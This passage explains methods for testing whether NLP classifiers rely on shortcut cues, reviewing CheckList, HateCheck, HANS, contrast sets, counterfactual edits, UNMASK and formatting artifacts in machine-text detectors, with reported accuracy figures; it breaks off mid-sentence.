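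The last two types compare predictions before and after an edit, so they work on texts without gold labels. For minimum functionality tests, the tester usually writes templates, which are sentences with slots. One of Ribeiro and colleagues' templates is "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." If the tester lists 4 negations, 6 positive verbs and 10 things, a program can combine them into 4 × 6 × 10 = 240 sentences, all negative. The CheckList software uses RoBERTa to suggest words for a slot. For "I really ___ the flight", it suggests "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", which the tester sorts into positive and negative lists.

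The failure rate is the share of cases in which the classifier doesn't give the expected output. If it gets 60 of the 240 sentences wrong, the failure rate is 25%. All 60 could contain the same negation, such as "can't say I", so it helps to check which words the failures share. For invariance tests, Ribeiro and colleagues counted a failure only if the predicted label changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1. For directional tests, they counted a failure if the probability moved by more than 0.1 in the wrong direction.

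### Failures in sentiment classifiers

In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment services sold by Microsoft, Google and Amazon, along with BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on SST-2. The table shows failure rates for six of their tests.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
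| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 41.0% | 36.6% | 42.2% | 18.8% | 11.0% |
| "The company is Australian." | 0.0% | 7.6% | 4.8% | 94.6% | 81.8% |
| Location swapped (invariance) | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Negative phrase added (directional) | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |

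The results in the second row are what we would expect if the classifiers reacted to "awful" and ignored the "wasn't" that follows. Results on ordinary test data showed little sign of this problem. BERT correctly classified 91.5% of the SST-2 validation sentences that contain a negation, and RoBERTa 93.9%.

However, a high failure rate does not always mean that a model relies on a shortcut. BERT and RoBERTa did badly on the neutral sentence "The company is Australian" because their training data, SST-2, has only positive and negative labels. The researchers counted any probability of positive sentiment between one third and two thirds as neutral, but the models had not been trained to produce such values.

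CheckList can also distinguish classifiers that have nearly the same accuracy on a benchmark. In another task, deciding whether two questions were duplicates, BERT was 91.1% accurate and RoBERTa 91.3%. When the questions differed only in that one had "before" where the other had "after", BERT wrongly called them duplicates 98.0% of the time and RoBERTa 34.4%.

Templates make it easy to isolate a suspected cue. In one test of a reading-comprehension model, the passages had the form "John is not a doctor, Mary is", followed by the question "Who is a doctor?" The model wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time. With the names swapped, it wrongly chose the woman only 3.2% of the time. When "secretary" replaced "doctor", it wrongly chose the man 4.0% of the time and the woman 60.5% of the time. The grammar was the same throughout, so difficulty with negation alone can't explain the difference.

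Ribeiro and colleagues also studied whether CheckList helps other people find bugs. Microsoft's sentiment team had already tested its service on public benchmarks and on its own sets for negation and emojis. In a session of about five hours, the team came up with roughly 30 tests, implemented about 20, and found many bugs it had not known about. Its ideas for tests included hashtags such as "#IHateYou" and implied negation, as in "I wish it was good".

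In a second study, eighteen people with experience in language processing had two hours, including instructions, to test the BERT duplicate-question model. Six had no guidance and served as a comparison group, six had the list of abilities, and six had the list and the template tools.

| Average per person | No guidance | List of abilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
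| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Bugs rated worth fixing, or worse | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the increase in bugs found came from the list alone. Adding templates multiplied the number of cases by about 40, but the rise from 5.5 to 6.2 bugs is within the reported margins for groups of six. Participants rated the severity of the bugs they found, and the totals were nearly identical when a new person rated the same bugs.

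### How researchers built HateCheck

Keyword rules are especially tempting in hate speech detection, because hateful posts often contain slurs or the names of groups. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) wrote *HateCheck*, a set of tests for this task in the style of CheckList. They define hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, such as a religious or ethnic group, or at people for belonging to one.

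They began with 59 candidate functions, each a kind of text that a detector should label correctly. These came from earlier research on abusive language and detectors' errors, and from interviews with 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that work on online hate. Several interviewees were worried that moderation systems flag counter speech, in which people quote or refer to a hateful statement to oppose it.

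Röttger and colleagues kept 29 functions that they could test with single English texts and clear gold labels. They left out humour, for example, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful. Eighteen of the functions cover hateful content, including threats, dehumanising descriptions, slurs and deliberate misspellings. The other 11 cover non-hateful content that resembles it. The researchers wrote each non-hateful case as a contrast to a hateful one, changing as little as possible, so "I love immigrants" differs from a hateful sentence by one word.

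Röttger and colleagues produced 3,901 cases, 3,495 of them from 460 templates. The templates cover seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Ten trained annotators then checked the labels, with five judging each case. At least four of the five agreed with the intended label on 99.4% of the cases. The researchers removed the remaining 22 cases and all others made from the same templates, which left 3,728.

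### Why the non-hateful cases matter most

A detector that flags every text containing a slur or the name of a protected group would get nearly all the hateful cases right, and so would one that classified texts by their meaning. Only the non-hateful cases with the same words can distinguish the two. These cases are counter-evidence examples, written on purpose instead of collected from existing data.

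Röttger and colleagues tested four detectors. Two were BERT models fine-tuned on different collections of labelled tweets. The other two were commercial products, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja, as they were in December 2020 and January 2021. The table shows each detector's accuracy. A reclaimed slur is one that members of the targeted group use among themselves without hostility.

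| Type of text | Gold label | BERT, first tweet set | BERT, second tweet set | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit hatred of a group | hateful | 88.6% | 90.7% | 98.6% | 7.9% |
| Negated hateful statement | non-hateful | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Hateful use of a slur | hateful | 60.4% | 41.0% | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Reclaimed slur | non-hateful | 39.5% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 18.5% |
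| Hate with swearing | hateful | 82.9% | 72.9% | 100% | 1.4% |
| Harmless swearing | non-hateful | 99.0% | 100% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Positive statement about a group | non-hateful | 21.7% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 100% |
| Counter speech that quotes hate | non-hateful | 26.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| All hateful cases | hateful | 75.5% | 65.5% | 89.5% | 9.0% |
| All non-hateful cases | non-hateful | 36.0% | 48.5% | 48.2% | 86.6% |

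Perspective recognised explicit hatred almost every time, but it also flagged 96% of sentences that negate a hateful statement, such as one saying that no member of a group deserves to die. The two BERT models did much the same. But all three models were good at telling hateful swearing from harmless swearing, so they were not simply flagging every rude word.

The rows have to be read in pairs. SiftNinja scored 96.2% on negated hate, but it labelled almost everything non-hateful. Overall accuracy is also misleading because about 69% of the cases are hateful. A program that labelled every text hateful would beat both BERT models, which scored 63.2% and 60.2%.

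A model's average score on one function can hide the fact that it treats each word differently. HateCheck tests five reclaimed slurs, with 15 to 19 cases each. The first BERT model averaged 39.5% on these cases, but it got every case wrong for three of the slurs, every case right for another, and 89.5% right for the fifth. This pattern suggests that the model was reacting to particular words rather than sometimes understanding the context.

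The templates differ only in the group they name, so they also allow a fair comparison between groups. The first BERT model was right on 34.9% of the template cases about women and on 69% to 74% of the same cases about any other group. The second BERT model did worst on cases about disabled people, with 37.1% right. Perspective was right on about 80% of the cases for every group.

### HateCheck in other languages and on later models

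*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended the tests to Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. Native speakers adapted the English cases instead of translating them literally, producing 36,582 cases. The researchers dropped reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalent. A multilingual network fine-tuned on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets scored below 50% accuracy on negated hate in every language, from 10.0% in Hindi to 43.6% in Mandarin. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) has since applied the approach to languages spoken in Southeast Asia, including Tamil and Singlish.

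Later models do much better on some of the functions. Das, Pandey and Mukherjee (2023), in *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection*, gave GPT-3.5 a definition of hate speech and asked it for a yes-or-no answer. On the English cases, it scored at least 97% on every hateful function, 91.0% on negated hate and 75.3% on reclaimed slurs. It still did poorly on counter speech, scoring 41.0% on texts that quote hate and 59.6% on texts that refer to it. On Arabic counter speech that quotes hate, it scored 1.4%.

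*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) found the same weakness in three open models. On average across several definitions of hate speech, they mislabelled 77% to 94% of the texts that quote hate to oppose it. Llama 3 also mislabelled 71% of the reclaimed slurs.

A system can recognise a reclaimed slur and still give the text a high hate score. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) asked general chat models and specialised moderation models to identify reclaimed uses of three slurs and to rate the texts. Texts that a system classed as likely reclaimed uses often still received high scores for hate or harassment. WildGuard, a moderation model, flagged every reclaimed example as harmful. Specialised models were not consistently better than general ones at identifying reclaimed uses. When a system can identify these uses, a failure to understand context cannot fully explain its high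 scores.

### HANS and its three heuristics

HateCheck covers a wide range of texts, whereas HANS targets a few specific shortcuts. It is a challenge set for NLI, which means that its authors wrote it so that known shortcuts give wrong answers. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that classifiers trained on MNLI followed three rules:

- Under the lexical overlap heuristic, a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words.
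- Under the subsequence heuristic, it entails any unbroken run of its words.
- Under the constituent heuristic, it entails any complete grammatical unit within it, such as a clause.

Each rule is a special case of the one above it. Among the MNLI training pairs to which each rule applies, far more support the rule than contradict it, so a classifier can improve its training accuracy by learning any of the three. The contradicting pairs may do little to stop it from learning the overlap rule. Of the 261 pairs that contradict that rule, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a classifier could label those correctly with a second shortcut about negation.

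For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, or 30,000 in all. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, so a classifier could not reject a hypothesis merely for being odd. Where a template depended on a particular use of a verb, they chose only verbs that appear in that use at least 50 times in MNLI. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so they counted predictions of "neutral" or "contradiction" as non-entailment.

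| Heuristic | Pair where it fails | MNLI pairs for / against | BERT where the rule is right | BERT where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." | 2,158 / 261 | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." | 1,274 / 72 | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." | 1,004 / 58 | 98% | 16% |

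BERT had scored 84% on MNLI, but its overall accuracy on HANS was about 55% because it predicted entailment almost every time. Guessing would give a similar overall accuracy, but with about 50% in each of the last two columns. Three older networks in the same study showed an even stronger tendency to predict entailment, with accuracies between 1% and 11% where the rules fail.

To check whether the pairs were simply hard, McCoy and colleagues gave a sample to 95 online workers, who averaged 76% accuracy, and to three linguists, who averaged 97%. The workers found HANS harder than MNLI, but they were about equally accurate on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%). If they had been following the heuristics, they would have done much worse on the non-entailed pairs, as BERT did.

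### Later scores on HANS

The pattern in the 2019 scores also appears in models newer than BERT. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two much larger networks, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on a small part of MNLI. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) tested GPT-4o without fine-tuning, and *C2PO* (2025) gives a score for the older GPT-4. The BERT averages in the table come from the six accuracies above.

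| Model | MNLI | HANS where the rule is right | HANS where it is wrong | HANS overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned (2019) | 84% | 97% | 12% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned (2026) | 92.0% | 99.9% | 39.2% | 69.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned (2026) | 92.8% | 99.2% | 45.1% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4, prompted (2025) | 80.1% | not given | not given | 65.1% |
| GPT-4o, prompted (2025) | 91% | not given | not given | 82% |

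Both fine-tuned models in Gao and colleagues' 2026 study score above 90% on MNLI but still do worse than chance where the heuristics give the wrong answer, so size alone does not fix the problem. Bandel and colleagues' RoBERTa-large, a far smaller model, got most of the pairs with misleading word overlap right. However, it was trained on the full MNLI training set, while Gao and colleagues' models were trained on only part of it.

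Training that targets the shortcuts helps somewhat. Gao and colleagues built written guidance about good and bad ways to solve the task into the training objective, which raised the two scores on cases where the rules fail to 47.5% and 50.3%. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT to discount the cues their method had found in MNLI. Accuracy on the misleading overlap pairs rose from 9.5% to 54.3%, but results varied widely between training runs.

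A model's overall HANS score can also rise because it predicts one label more often. When Min and colleagues added a formal outline of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, GPT-4o's HANS score rose from 82% to 87%, but its MNLI score fell from 91% to 75%. They traced both changes to a greater tendency to predict non-entailment. The model trained in *C2PO* scored 99.6% on HANS but only 65.9% on MNLI. A low score need not mean that a network lacks the necessary knowledge, as Delbari and Pilehvar (2025) argue in another paper called *Beyond Accuracy*.

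### What templates gain and lose

With templates, an investigator can control the words, be certain of the labels and generate as many cases as needed. Templates also make it less likely that an unlucky choice of examples will miss a bug. In the CheckList user study, people who wrote cases by hand often tested the right ability but missed the failure because their few sentences were too similar.

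A large number of test cases can, however, make a result look more precise than it is. HANS has 5,000 misleading overlap pairs, and BERT got 16% of them right. If the pairs were independent, the standard error would be √(0.16 × 0.84 / 5,000), or about half a percentage point. But they come from five templates, on which BERT scored 0%, 0%, 18%, 25% and 39%. If those templates are a sample of the sentence structures that could mislead the overlap rule, the standard error is the standard deviation of the five scores divided by √5, or about 7.5 points. Different templates could have produced a score of 5% or 30%.

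Template sentences are also short and sometimes strange. The average HateCheck case has about nine words, and HANS contains sentences like "The judge by the actor stopped the banker." Results on such texts may not carry over to longer ones. Perspective correctly classified 98% of HateCheck's harmless swearing as non-hateful. *HateBench* (2025) later tested it on texts written by language models and labelled by people. Its accuracy on non-hateful texts was 81.5% for GPT-3.5's and 46.3% for GPT-4's, which contained profanity three times as often (53% against 17%). *HateBench* gives the profanity as one of two reasons for the weaker results on GPT-4's texts. The comparison doesn't isolate swearing, but it suggests that 100 short sentences were not enough to establish how Perspective handles it.

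The tester decides how many cases of each kind to include, so a failure rate on templates does not estimate how often a classifier will fail in use. Real comments may contain very little negated hate or a great deal of it.

Finally, a classifier can learn the templates. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates to BERT's training data, its HANS accuracy rose to 100% in all six groups. They then repeated the experiment with some templates left out of training. BERT did well on several of these, scoring 93% on one type of misleading subsequence pair where it had previously scored 1%. But its accuracy on pairs where a passive premise entails the hypothesis fell from 100% to zero. The added data contained passives only in non-entailed pairs, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise means non-entailment.

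McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on a separate set of misleading pairs, built from comparisons and using different vocabulary. Training on all the HANS templates raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73% on the short pairs, but only from 26% to 33% on the long ones. They suggest that accuracy rose more on the short pairs because most HANS sentences are short.

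## What happens to the prediction when the cue is edited out?

Texts that contain a cue usually differ from texts without it in other ways, such as their use of "any" words in the invented counts for "never". An investigator who edits the cue out of a text can compare two versions with the same topic, the same writer and mostly the same wording, so a change in the prediction must come from something the edit changed.

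An edit may change more than the cue. Deleting "never" from "He never said anything" leaves an ungrammatical sentence, and rewriting the original as "He stayed silent" removes "anything" as well. Two more edits can separate the effects of the two words. "He never spoke" keeps "never" and drops "anything", while "He refused to say anything" does the reverse. If the probability of contradiction falls only when "never" is removed, the classifier is probably relying on "never".

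What an edit can reveal also depends on whether it changes the gold label.

| Type of edit | What a correct classifier does | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Label-preserving, such as replacing "Spielberg" with another name | keeps its prediction | it relies on something the edit removed |
| Label-flipping, such as replacing "brilliant" with "dull" | changes its prediction | it relies on something the edit left in place, or doesn't understand the new words |

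### Contrast sets

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) describes label-flipping edits to the test examples of ten datasets, made by researchers who knew the datasets well and had often created them. In one dataset, a classifier decides whether a statement supports or opposes a claim. The statement that school uniforms emphasise social divisions opposes the claim that school uniforms should be worn. Changing "worn" to "banned" in the claim reverses the label but leaves nearly every other word in place, so a classifier that relied on those other words would give the same answer as before.

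An example's contrast set is a sample of edited versions within a small distance of the original, each with its own correct label. Gardner and colleagues let the editors judge what counted as a small distance. They measured consistency, the share of sets in which the classifier labels the original and all its edited versions correctly.

Consistency, the share of pairs in which both texts are labelled correctly, shows whether a classifier ignores the edits. Suppose there are two labels and each original has one edited version with the opposite label. A classifier that gives both texts the same label gets exactly one of them right, so its accuracy is 50% but its consistency is zero. Random guessing would also have an accuracy of 50%, with a consistency of 25%.

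| Task | Classifier | Original test set | Edited examples | Consistency | Edits per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | BERT | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.0 |
| For or against a claim | RoBERTa | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% | 1.0 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | RoBERTa | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% | 4.8 |
| Order of two events | CogCompTime 2.0 | 73.2% | 63.3% | 40.6% | 1.7 |

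On the film reviews, BERT's error rate was 6.2% for the originals and 15.8% for the edited versions. These add up to 22.0%, almost exactly the share of pairs on which BERT was inconsistent. If BERT was as accurate on the originals of the 488 edited reviews as on the full test set, hardly any pair can have contained two errors. A single error in a pair means that BERT gave both reviews the same label, so in about a fifth of the pairs its prediction stayed the same even though the sentiment was reversed.

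Consistency scores from different datasets aren't directly comparable, because a set with more edits is harder to get entirely right. RoBERTa's consistency on the yes-or-no questions was 59%. It would have been about 17% if the model's errors had been independent, so the errors were concentrated in certain sets.

Difficulty does not explain BERT's drop on the edited film reviews. To check whether the edited texts were harder, the researchers labelled at least 100 originals and their edited versions in each of four datasets, leaving out texts they had edited themselves. On the film reviews, they scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions.

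Failure on a contrast set does not identify the cue that caused it, so it helps if editors record what kind of change they made. For example, the system for ordering events got 66.5% of the examples right when the edit changed the order in which the text mentioned the events, and 60.0% when the edit changed a word such as "before". High consistency is weaker evidence than low consistency, since a few edits cannot cover every way of changing a label.

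### Edits by crowd workers

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had already collected similar edits from online workers for *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019). Each worker had to reverse the sentiment of a film review while keeping the text coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. Some changed a rating from 3 stars to 8. Others put praise in sarcastic quotation marks, or turned a fact into a hope by changing "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic". The final collection has 2,440 pairs of reviews.

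The researchers trained classifiers on 1,707 originals, on the revised version of each, or on both. The table compares BERT with a support vector machine, which here adds up word weights much as the simple film-review classifier does.

| Classifier | Training reviews | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on revised reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word weights | original | 80.0% | 51.0% |
| Word weights | revised | 58.3% | 91.2% |
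| Word weights | both | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| BERT | original | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| BERT | revised | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| BERT | both | 88.5% | 95.1% |

Suppose a classifier adds up word weights, and the words an editor leaves alone contribute +2 to a review's total. To make the review negative, the editor replaces "fascinating" (+0.5) with "mind-numbing" (−1). The total falls from 2.5 to 1, so the classifier still labels the review positive. In practice, editors rarely changed words such as "romantic", which had a positive weight, and "horror", which had a negative one. Training on both versions of each review weakens these cues because every unchanged word then appears equally often with each label.

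Some of the drop may be due to a difference in style between the revised reviews and the originals, which were the classifier's only training data. BERT distinguished original reviews from revised ones 77.3% of the time, so the editing left traces.

Editors also disagreed about which words to change. Two editors revised each review, and on average the words that both changed made up only about 26% of the words that either changed. For the longest reviews, the figure was 16%. A word that an editor left alone may therefore still matter to the sentiment.

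For NLI, workers revised either the premise or the hypothesis of an SNLI pair, once for each of the two remaining labels, and left the other sentence unchanged. BERT, trained on about 500,000 ordinary pairs, scored 90.4% on ordinary test pairs, 74.3% on pairs with revised hypotheses and 54.3% on pairs with revised premises.

The revised premises are a particularly good test for hypothesis cues because the hypothesis stays the same while the label changes. A network given only the hypotheses scored 69.0% on the original pairs and 15.4% on those with revised premises, far below the 34.6% for always choosing the most common label. The score is this low because the network gives a hypothesis the same label whatever the premise is. A label that was right for the original pair is therefore wrong for both revised pairs, and one that was wrong for the original (31% of cases) is right for exactly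 one of the two. The expected accuracy is 31% / 2, or 15.5%.

BERT scored well above 15.4% on the same pairs, so it used the premises. But its accuracy was 36 points lower than on ordinary pairs, which suggests that the unchanged hypotheses often led it to predict the old label.

### How edits can strengthen other cues

Editing can strengthen word cues, because workers who edit sentences have habits, just like workers who write them. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found that Kaushik and colleagues' NLI edits strengthened two well-known cues. He (2022) gives the figures in *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP*, a set of lecture slides. Among pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis, the share of contradictions rose from 52% in the original data to 66% in the counterfactual data. Among pairs whose hypothesis shared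 more than 90% of its words with the premise, the share of entailments rose from 66% to 77%.

The instruction to change as little as possible probably contributed, because inserting "no" is a quick way to turn an entailed hypothesis into a contradiction. "No" was among the words workers most often added for this purpose.

Joshi and He then tested whether the stronger correlation affected classifiers. They trained some on the counterfactual data and others on the same number of ordinary SNLI pairs, and tested both on MNLI pairs that contained a negation word but were not contradictions. The classifiers trained on counterfactual data averaged 55.7%, and the others averaged 63.3%.

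A test built from label-flipping edits cannot detect reliance on a cue that the editors used to flip the labels. For example, if editors habitually create contradictions by adding "not", a classifier that predicts contradiction whenever it finds "not" will pass the test.

Training on edits can also teach a classifier to ignore words that matter. In one example, a simple classifier trained on two short reviews, "The book is good" and "The movie is boring", gives "good" a weight of +1 and "boring" a weight of −1. An editor then reverses the reviews to "The book is not good" and "The movie is fascinating". In the combined data, "good" appears once with each label, so its weight falls to zero, like that of "book". This happens only because the editor inserted "not" instead of replacing "good" with "bad".

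Joshi and He found the same problem in RoBERTa. They trained it on 1,400 examples in which all the edits inserted words or short phrases. On new insertions, it scored 79.3%, compared with 74.9% for a version trained on ordinary SNLI pairs. On edits that added or removed a negation, it scored 55.0%, compared with 69.3% for the SNLI version.

In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) also found that training on edited examples gave no advantage over adding a similar amount of ordinary data, and sometimes made classifiers less robust to challenge examples. They still consider such edits worth collecting for evaluation, where experts can choose which phenomena to target.

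### How UNMASK tests a named cue

Ravuru and Srivastava automated label-preserving edits in UNMASK, a system that also finds the cues to test.

UNMASK begins with 5,000 MNLI pairs. GPT-4o reads them in small batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns. For each pattern, it writes a line of code that returns true or false for any pair. The same code can count how often the pattern occurs in a dataset and check whether an edit has removed it.

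GPT-4o produced 625 patterns. Deleting near-duplicate descriptions left 395. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, then checked whether each pattern's code matched its description, and 301 patterns remained after repairs. Merging similar patterns that occurred in largely the same texts left 172.

Next, UNMASK tests every pattern against every label on 70% of the pairs, controlling the false discovery rate at 5% and requiring an odds ratio of at least 1.5. Patterns that pass must pass again on the other 30%. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten patterns with the best combined score for odds ratio, frequency and precision. All ten then passed the screen on counter-evidence examples.

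In the editing stage, GPT-4o rewrites a pair to remove the patterns while preserving its gold label. Its instructions forbid replacing a listed word with an unlisted synonym. Code then checks that the patterns are gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without seeing the intended label. If an edit fails either check, GPT-4o receives feedback and tries again.

UNMASK then measures how the edit affects the classifier:

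Δp = P(associated label | edited pair) − P(associated label | original pair)

The associated label is the one that goes with the cue. If the probability of contradiction falls from 0.90 to 0.78, Δp is −12 percentage points. Over n edited pairs, a paired t-test compares the mean change with its standard error:

t = mean Δp / (s / √n)

where s is the standard deviation of the individual changes. UNMASK counts a cue as used if the mean Δp is below −3 points and the p-value is below 0.01. The table gives the mean Δp for BERT over three training runs.

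| Pattern in MNLI | Associated label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Mean Δp | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | both use it |
| Shared words exceed half of the shorter sentence | entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | both use it |
| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | both use it |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | both use it |
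| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | both use it |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | both use it |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | only BERT uses it |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | only BERT uses it |
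| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | only BERT uses it |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | no finding of use |

The verdicts were the same in all three runs. The odds ratio did not predict the size of the effect. The three overlap patterns had some of the lowest odds ratios and the largest effects. (Ravuru and Srivastava's introduction gives the odds ratio of 2.86 for "never" alone, but their code for this pattern covers 21 negation words.)

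### How far to trust the UNMASK verdicts

Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that neither network used the pattern with the odds ratio of 10.01, but their test leaves open whether either network used it. The pattern's mean Δp for BERT was −7.4 points, close to the −7.9 points for negation words, which did pass the test. The difference was that the pattern had only 27 edited pairs, while negation words had 421. In the reported run for BERT, t was −1.64 and the p-value was 0.11. A true effect of this size, relative to the variation between pairs, would need about 70 pairs to reach the threshold. Ravuru and Srivastava put the test's power at 0.34, meaning that it would detect such an effect about one time in three.

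RoBERTa's result for "there" or "is" followed by "no" is much better evidence that a network does not rely on a cue. Across 78 edited pairs, the mean change in its probabilities was almost zero (t = −0.11). BERT's probabilities fell significantly after the same edits.

UNMASK removes all the patterns in a text together, so it can overstate the effect of each. If one edit removes four patterns and the probability falls by 20 points, UNMASK attributes the full 20 points to each pattern, although all four together caused that fall. The results for the three overlap patterns may well reflect one effect counted three times. On Civil Comments, all ten cues passed when removed together, but BERT's result for interjections was no longer significant when the edits removed only that cue (p = 0.068).

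An edit can also miss part of a cue. In a published example, the original hypothesis uses "neither", "nor" and "no one" to deny that certain temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form. The edited version says the temples "cannot" take that form because the style is "unknown". The code counts the negation pattern as removed because its list contains "can't" but not "cannot". A network that reacts to negation in general would still react to the edited version, so Δp could understate the network's reliance on negation here.

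Changes in meaning can push the estimate the other way. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 kept the gold label, including 45 of the 50 NLI edits. The five NLI failures were borderline, such as "never" softened to "rarely". But if one edit in ten changed a contradiction into a neutral pair, and a good classifier lowered the probability of contradiction by 80 points for those edits, the mean Δp would be −8 points without any reliance on the cue. That is as large as several effects in the table, although small changes in meaning would usually cause smaller falls.

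### Why no sentiment cue passed

None of the five groups of opinion words that Ravuru and Srivastava could test on SST-2 passed, and neither did any of the eight on IMDB. The mean Δp on SST-2 was −0.26 points. Ravuru and Srivastava expected these results because sentiment words express the label itself, and they take the results as evidence that the networks had learned to ignore these correlations.

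The edits could not have shown whether the classifier does more than count positive expressions. Each edit had to remove the listed words while keeping the review positive. If "a superb film" becomes "a film I would gladly see again", the new text still contains praise, so a classifier that only counted positive expressions would give much the same answer to both versions. Banning synonyms doesn't solve the problem, because a positive review has to express approval somehow.

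Other praise in a long review also keeps Δp small, and IMDB reviews average 231 tokens. Suppose "superb" contributes 0.8 to a total log-odds of 6 in a word-weight classifier. Deleting the word lowers the probability of a positive label from 99.75% to 99.45%, a change of −0.3 points. In a review where "superb" was the only evidence, the same deletion would lower it from 69% to 50%. Δp is about 60 times as large in the second case, although the classifier gives the word the same weight in both. Measuring the change in log-odds instead would avoid this discrepancy, because that change is −0.8 in both cases.

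Another of Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments suggests that BERT does use at least some of the information these words represent. They used LEACE, a method that erases chosen information from a network's internal representation of a text. When they applied it to the eight IMDB cues, accuracy fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. They point out that LEACE removes sentiment information much more broadly than deleting a few words does, so the result can't show how much BERT relies on "superb". Both sentiment experiments used a single training run of one type of network.

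Opinion words are necessary features, so a better test would keep them and change the context, as in "I expected a superb film and got this one." If the classifier still predicts a positive label, it is giving the word "superb" more weight than the rest of the sentence.

### Edits that change only the formatting

Some cues can be removed without changing any words, which makes it much easier to preserve the gold label. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, studied classifiers that label a text as written by a person or by a language model. They examined ten collections of scientific writing, including three of abstracts from the preprint server arXiv.

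Voznyuk and Grabovoy first looked for cues in the data with a surface probe, a simple classifier given 27 measurements of a text but none of its words. The measurements include sentence length, average word length, and the rates of punctuation marks, capital letters and line breaks. They scored the probe by macro-F1. For each class, F1 combines the share of that class's texts that the classifier identifies with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct. Macro-F1 is the average of these scores over the classes, and a perfect score is 1.

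The probe scored between 0.951 and 0.997 on the three sets of arXiv abstracts. Its scores fell to between 0.729 and 0.752 after the researchers standardised spaces, line breaks, quotation marks and dashes. The human abstracts had kept the line breaks of their source files and had a median line length of 76 characters, compared with about 480 for the language models' abstracts, which were unbroken blocks. In one set, every human abstract contained a double space, compared with 2% of the machine-written ones, so a program that looked only for a double space would have been about 99% accurate.

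DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, cannot use this cue because it discards line breaks when it divides a text into tokens, while RoBERTa keeps them. When both were trained and tested on the same three sets, RoBERTa scored at least 0.995 and DeBERTa at most 0.773.

To test whether existing detectors relied on formatting, Voznyuk and Grabovoy edited 500 machine-written texts from each collection. They standardised the formatting, then gave each text the formatting of human texts from the same collection, breaking lines at typical lengths and adding double spaces, curly quotation marks and long dashes at the usual rates. A program confirmed that the letters and digits were unchanged, so neither a second model nor a person needed to check for changes in wording.

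Any reformatting might disturb a detector, so the researchers also made a placebo edit. They put each text through the same process but gave it the typical formatting of the collection's machine-written texts. They then calculated two measures:

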